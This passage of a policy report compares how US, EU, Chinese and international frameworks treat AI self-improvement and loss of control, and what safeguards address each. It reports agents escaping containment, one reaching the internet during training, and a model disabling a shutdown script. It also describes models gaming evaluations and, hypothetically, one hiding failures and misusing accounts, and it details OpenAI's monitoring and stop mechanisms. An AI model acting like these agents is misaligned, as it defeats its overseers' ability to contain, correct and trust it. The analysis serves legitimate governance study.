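The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers large developers' internal use of their models, which is where self-improvement would happen. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, according to CalMatters. It must also publish a framework that includes its capability thresholds for catastrophic risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. A company whose agents do most of its research therefore has to consider whether those agents might evade control, but it doesn't have to tell the state that its research has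 become five times as fast.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law, and the two now share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's definition therefore also omits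 self-improvement.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes that each report must also state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. Over a few years, these reports could show regulators how many incidents start inside the laboratories.

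The events at OpenAI show how hard these categories may be to apply. Reportable incidents in New York include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside an evaluation, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The July agents were in an evaluation, and METR saw no sign of intent to deceive people. The September agent was in training, but it didn't break into anything. Neither incident injured anyone. A developer could argue in good faith that such cases fall outside the category, even though both are the kind of early failure that regulators would want to hear about.

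American federal guidance is older and more general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risks includes the ability to shut down or modify a system among practical safety measures. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* argues that most such frameworks assume a person can observe, evaluate and intervene, and that this assumption may not hold under recursive self-improvement. If that is right, adding self-improvement to a list of risks wouldn't be enough, because the remedies for the other risks also depend on people being able to do those things.

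### The international expert reports

Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report's writers had full discretion over its content.

In the report, loss of control has its own heading under malfunctions, but automated research does not. AI that speeds up AI research comes up in the discussion of how abilities might develop by 2030. According to the report, progress could slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up the research itself. This makes self-improvement mainly a source of uncertainty about the forecast. It could bring forward every danger in the report and make the report itself out of date.

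According to a summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to pose the full risk of loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as telling a test from real use. Some models had also found loopholes in evaluations. The report came out in February, five months before the agents at OpenAI found many more. The break-in is consistent with the report's conclusion, since the report reserves "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining it, and OpenAI did regain it. But the break-in suggests that systems were quickly getting closer to having the abilities they lacked.

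The report also puts risks to human autonomy under a separate heading. That section covers evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement. This matters for self-improvement because reviewers with that bias are the most likely to approve a successor AI they don't understand. A reader who looked only under "loss of control" could miss this evidence.

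In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gave loss of control its own heading, for research into how to assess the risk. Neither it nor the International AI Safety Report binds developers, and the latter makes no specific policy recommendations.

### China's national framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, a national standards committee guided by the country's internet regulator. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024.

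The 2024 version (available in English in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2025) divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the committee wrote in 2024 that it couldn't rule out a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. In 2025 it added an earlier step, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which the AI would acquire resources and seek power. The 2025 text therefore treated a jump in ability as a possible beginning of loss of control, though such a leap could come from a human discovery as well as from AI research.

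In the preface to the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 writes that AI already shows a 自加速态势, a "self-accelerating trend", in which models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and undergo 自我递归提升, "recursive self-improvement". The committee calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can predict and control. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) summarises this as a warning that the trend could exceed human control. The Chinese wording is slightly more tentative about that outcome, but it presents the trend itself as a fact.

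Loss of control has a much larger place in the same document, under several headings:

- The last of the five governing principles is 可信应用、防范失控, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". It singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control.
- Among the risks inherent in models is 行为偏离预期, "behaviour departing from expectations". The examples include a model that disabled a shutdown script and models that broke out of test environments into real systems.
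- Among the risks to cybersecurity are agents that launch attacks by themselves while pursuing a legitimate task.
- Among the "derivative" risks, which arise from AI's effects on society, is the possibility that AI might 脱离人类控制, "break away from human control".

This classification divides what other documents call loss of control among three headings: design flaws, security threats and dangers to society. One advantage is that the team that fixes a model's training can work on the design flaw without waiting for anyone to settle whether AI might threaten humanity. But a single incident like the Hugging Face break-in would fit under at least two headings, so someone adding up the entries would count it more than once.

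TC260 lists the risks of synthetic data, meaning data that models generate, under data quality, although training on such data is also a mechanism of self-improvement. If developers repeatedly mix synthetic data into training without proper checks, errors and biases can accumulate and grow. This is one way flaws could pass from each generation of models to the next.

TC260 proposes to grade risks by factors such as the setting, the AI's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. A model that designs its own successor inside one company would rank high on intelligence but might rank low on scale of use. Its grade would depend on how much weight an assessor gave each factor.

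In CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes the framework, which isn't law, as guidance that regulators can use as a 标尺 ("yardstick") when supervising companies. China's firmer rules concern agents. A policy issued by three government bodies in May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. These measures would apply to an agent that did AI research as they would to any other agent, but they cover its conduct rather than what it builds.

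### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official Chinese language about self-improvement appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, on November 16, 2026. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), sets out four challenges, two of which relate to self-improvement.

The first challenge is that AI changes by itself. According to the essay, advanced agents already show 持续自我进化 ("continuous self-evolution"), so traditional assessment methods can't easily predict the limits of their abilities. This is a problem for regulators, and the essay doesn't link it to any particular harm.

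The second challenge is that dangers cross borders. The author first lists faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, then says it is "more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. The author warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people didn't expect, which could even threaten human survival. In this account misalignment arises during rapid improvement, so the author connects the two dangers much as Yudkowsky and Bostrom did.

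The Chinese terms don't all mean the same thing, and an English summary can easily blur them.

| Chinese term | Literal translation | Where it appears | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 自我递归提升 | recursive self-improvement | TC260, preface | A trend in AI as a whole |
| 持续自我进化 | continuous self-evolution | 青原, first challenge | A feature of advanced agents |
| 智能爆发 | outburst of intelligence | 青原, second challenge | A period when AI's goals might diverge from what people expect |
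| 脱离人类约束的迹象 | signs of breaking away from human constraints | 青原, second challenge | Something frontier models already show |
| 失控 | loss of control | TC260, fifth principle | What developers and regulators should prevent |

"Self-evolution" is the vaguest of these terms. The author doesn't specify whether an agent that evolves is rewriting its own notes, updating its weights or designing a new model, and the first is already routine. The essay is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials think AI has begun to design its own successors, but better evidence that a Party journal now considers an intelligence explosion a respectable concern. On November 27, *Qiushi*'s website published an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), that repeats both passages.

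The proposed remedies are mild compared with the dangers the author describes. The author wants countries to draw safety red lines and keep AI under human control, but recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Cooperation on self-improvement would presumably come later. The author also proposes using AI at every stage of monitoring, testing and responding to AI, but does not discuss whether the AI doing the checking might share the flaws of the systems it checks.

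Some people in the Chinese industry think these dangers are still mostly American. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" too, according to The Korea Times. But in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on how to frame and prioritise them.

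### Research lists and taxonomies

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025 that divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, with no separate top-level category for self-improvement. The laboratory's tests, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, have more specific headings, including "uncontrolled AI research and development".

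"Uncontrolled AI research and development" is the clearest case of a separate heading, but the tests under it measure something narrower. In the 2026 edition, they cover how agents go wrong during self-evolution, when they add to their own memory and tools. None of the tests involves a model designing a successor. A developer could get an excellent result on them and still know very little about what would happen if it put an AI in charge of its next training run.

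Researchers who sort risks by cause find self-improvement hard to classify. The AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT started in 2024, gives each risk three labels: whether a person or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. If a model builds a successor with unchecked aims, the cause could be the company, which started the process, or the model, which designed the successor. The second label is also unclear, because the company meant to build a successor but not a disobedient one. The third is easy to assign, because the trouble starts before deployment.

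The repository also sorts risks by subject. It puts the ability to develop AI in a group of dangerous capabilities, which *Unmitigated?* also uses, and puts AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes in another group. This works better because nobody has to decide whether the ability always leads to the outcome.

Self-improvement is also hard to place in Chin's comparison by features, because one feature is whether someone intends the harm. People would intend it if a company used obedient models to take power, but perhaps nobody would if a successor model escaped. Sorting by features would therefore split self-improvement into at least two risks, one close to a coup and the other close to loss of control.

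### What each choice requires of a developer

| Text | Where self-improvement goes | Where loss of control goes | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Cause of loss of control, and a possible source of any systemic risk | One of four named risks | If it signs, assess the risk before major decisions and report before release |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Absent from the definition of catastrophic risk | "Evading the control" of a developer or user | Publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents |
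| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General warning sign, as a reason progress might accelerate | Own heading, under malfunctions | Nothing |
| TC260, version 3.0 | General warning sign, in the preface | A governing principle and several separate risks | Nothing binding, but regulators may use the text as a yardstick |
| *Qiushi* essay | General warning sign, and a setting for loss of control | Among dangers that cross borders | Nothing |
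| Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests | Own heading, as "uncontrolled AI research and development" | Split among deception, self-replication and other headings | Nothing, unless it adopts the tests |

Suppose a company's unreleased model now does nearly all of its research, which has become three times as fast. The model is honest and staff can switch it off. Under the European Code, the company would have to examine automated research as a possible cause of loss of control, and could reasonably decide that the risk was acceptable. In California, it would send the state a summary of its assessment of internal use, which might be short. Under the Chinese rules on agents, the test would be whether the company could interrupt the model, which it could. None of these texts would make the company slow down, or even report the speedup.

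If staff then caught the model hiding its work from them, most of these rules would apply much more strongly. The European assessment would have to address deception, Californian officials might be entitled to an incident report, and Chinese regulators would expect the company to block the behaviour and recover from it. A general warning about self-improvement would require nothing in either case. For now, most duties that depend on the pace of research itself are ones companies have set themselves, such as OpenAI's promise to halt if research reaches five times its 2024 rate.

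## Which safeguards answer which risk

Some safeguards address both self-improvement and loss of control, but several that companies adopted or proposed in 2026 would address only one. Listing self-improvement separately can therefore make a practical difference. The table sorts the safeguards by purpose. Here, a system is "correctable" if people can still direct, fix or stop it.

| Purpose | Safeguards |
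|---|---|
| Limit the pace of research | A wait before a new model helps to build the next; a block on training when abilities outrun safety; international tools for slowing down |
| Keep a given system correctable | Training without live internet access; monitoring; safety cases; the power to stop a job |
| Both | Checks before internal deployment; security of model weights; outside evaluators inside the company |

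Slower research also helps with control, because it gives people more time to make one system correctable before they build the next. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that this would still be true if AI did most or all of the alignment research, since the AI would need time too. Control measures do much less to slow research. A perfect off switch wouldn't slow it at all, and monitoring slows it only a little. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. A company with no chips to spare would have 100 ÷ 120, or 83%, of its former capacity left for the models. This one-time reduction is too small to cancel even a 1.7-fold speed-up.

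### Limits on pace

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a one-sentence open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models. They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

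Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, despite CNN's headline. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI may one day speed up development so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". This concern is about the speed of development and would apply even if the models behaved well.

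Amodei went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Outlook India, he gave self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in as two separate reasons for slowing down. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

Amodei's second essay, on November 30, proposed a law that would bar any model much more capable than earlier ones from helping to develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. People would use the time to study the model before it helped develop its successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction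 from running away. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, though he doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version of the wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That is a mild restriction. If each model takes 90 days to train and then waits 14 days before helping with the next, a generation takes 104 days instead of 90. A 90-day wait would make it 180 days. Neither wait limits how much each generation can improve on the last.

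Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, sees the proposal as a route to regulatory capture. He argues that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. But a waiting period would not affect a newcomer until its models caught up with the frontier, though by then its established rivals might well have shaped the details. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. This objection is harder to answer, because an agency that could extend the wait would have great power over a company's future.

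Rivals who don't wait are a bigger problem. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. If every generation delayed the Americans by a full 90 days, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. The actual delay would be shorter, because an older model could keep working during the wait. A law would at least bind all the American companies, and Amodei wants one partly because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. To hold back Chinese developers, he relies on export controls on chips and limits on their remote use of data centres. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if Chinese companies had to advance the frontier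 themselves.

Safeguards also need verification, because outsiders can't see which models a company uses for its own research. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, who would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, but thezvi reports that the evaluators get less than full access, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property. A waiting period should be one of the easier rules to check from inside, because an evaluator only has to establish whether a particular model worked on a particular project before a certain date.

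Opponents of any slowdown include President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", reports Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". His wait would apply even to a fast-improving series of models that people control, while Casar describes his ban in terms of control, regardless of how the AI was developed.

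### Keeping a system correctable

OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models several times in 2026. It described the August pause as a way to pace development, but the triggers were mostly problems with particular systems.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July | Use of frontier models in research clusters for jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Containment failure (the Hugging Face break-in) |
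| August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run; much of the work on Astra | Astra's cyber ability and the July containment failure, with fast research as a further reason |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Containment failure (an agent in training reached the internet) |

Research speed was at most a contributing cause of the pause. OpenAI's August announcement mentions rapid internal progress only after the break-in and Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put more weight on speed, saying that progress in models' abilities had accelerated significantly, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. But abilities can improve faster for reasons other than automated research. The conditions for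 restarting also concerned containment. In September, OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Nobody yet knows what the company would do about a well-contained model that made research too fast.

Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November to January to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, though no incident prompted the delay. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. The delay slows progress, but Anthropic can end it by making the model safer, even if research is going as fast as ever.

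OpenAI now also relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs ask developers to avoid rewarding cheating, to contain the model, to monitor it live and to keep records that nobody can alter afterwards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

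The September incident tested one of these arguments in practice. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did catch the agent. Written assumptions can still be false, but writing them down makes it easier to see which other training runs depend on the one that failed.

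Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Stopping the run still took about two and a half hours. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can end any research job's access to a model. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether a job may continue. The model can produce output for a job for at most 35 seconds after an order to stop it. If Control Room fails, every job loses access. A job that uses a model as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

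The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time people spend deciding, which was part of the problem in September. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Either that rule didn't cover the September alert or people didn't follow it. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the monitor can now send the order itself, which would remove the human delay when OpenAI allows it.

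### Internal deployment and model weights

Once a company's staff start using a model, it can speed up research and has more opportunities to cause trouble. At OpenAI, a model may get access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore monitors all internal deployments that use tools and relies less on isolation than it does during training. For Astra, it also introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The safety-case guidelines don't cover this stage, as The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

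A review before internal deployment could address both risks if reviewers assessed how much the model would speed up research as well as how it behaves. An alignment evaluation covers only behaviour. Amodei's proposed law also separates the two. It would require risk assessments for alignment, monitoring and security whenever a company begins using a new frontier model internally, and a separate waiting period to deal with speed. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants governments to develop common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Reviewers could use such measures to decide whether to delay a model even if it behaves well.

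Securing model weights helps with both risks. A thief with enough chips could use a stolen model for AI research and ignore any waiting period. A developer can stop jobs only on machines it controls, so it could not stop a copy running elsewhere, whether a spy or the model itself had made the copy.

### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose a company's new model makes research ten times as fast. It is honest, stays within its limits and stops when told to. Developing the next generation of models used to take six months and now takes about 18 days.

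The safeguards for correctability would detect no problem, because the model would pass its alignment evaluation, the monitors would flag nothing, and nobody would have a reason to stop its jobs. A waiting period would make each generation take much longer: 78 days with a 60-day wait, or 108 days with a 90-day wait. Research would then go about 2.3 or 1.7 times as fast as before, respectively, or somewhat faster if older models kept working during the wait.

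The earlier vaccine example shows how much this could help. At the old pace of research, the defence was ready a year before the threat. At ten times that pace, it would be 15 months late, because manufacturing and distribution would still take 18 months. At 2.3 times the old pace, it would be about five months late, and at 1.7 times, almost on time.

Now suppose another company's model speeds up research no more than the one it replaced. It manages staff calendars and files, and it has begun to hide its failures and use accounts without permission. A waiting period wouldn't apply, because the model isn't much more capable than its predecessor. Even after an extra year of development, the company could have deployed it with the same fault unless someone had used the time to look for it.

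| Safeguard | Well-behaved model, tenfold speed-up | Misbehaving model, no speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Delays its work on the next model | Doesn't apply |
| OpenAI's fivefold threshold | Requires a halt, but only after several months | Doesn't apply |
| Safety case and alignment evaluation | The model passes | Should keep it from wider use |
| Monitoring and the power to stop jobs | Nothing to stop | Should catch and stop it |
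| Security of model weights | Protects a very valuable model from thieves | Helps to keep copies where staff can shut them down |
| Embedded evaluators | Can measure the speed-up and check that the company waits | Can report the misbehaviour |

A company that listed only loss of control as a risk would test the fast model for honesty and obedience, get excellent results and put it to work at once. Its list would not require anyone to measure the speed-up or warn the people preparing defences. A company that listed only self-improvement would measure how much the office model helped with research, find no change and give the model little further attention. If it also listed cyberattacks, it might catch the misuse of accounts, but probably not the hidden failures.

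One broad heading could cover both models if it had one trigger for the pace of research and another for behaviour. OpenAI's governance framework has the broad heading but no trigger for pace, so the fast model could pass through it without delay.
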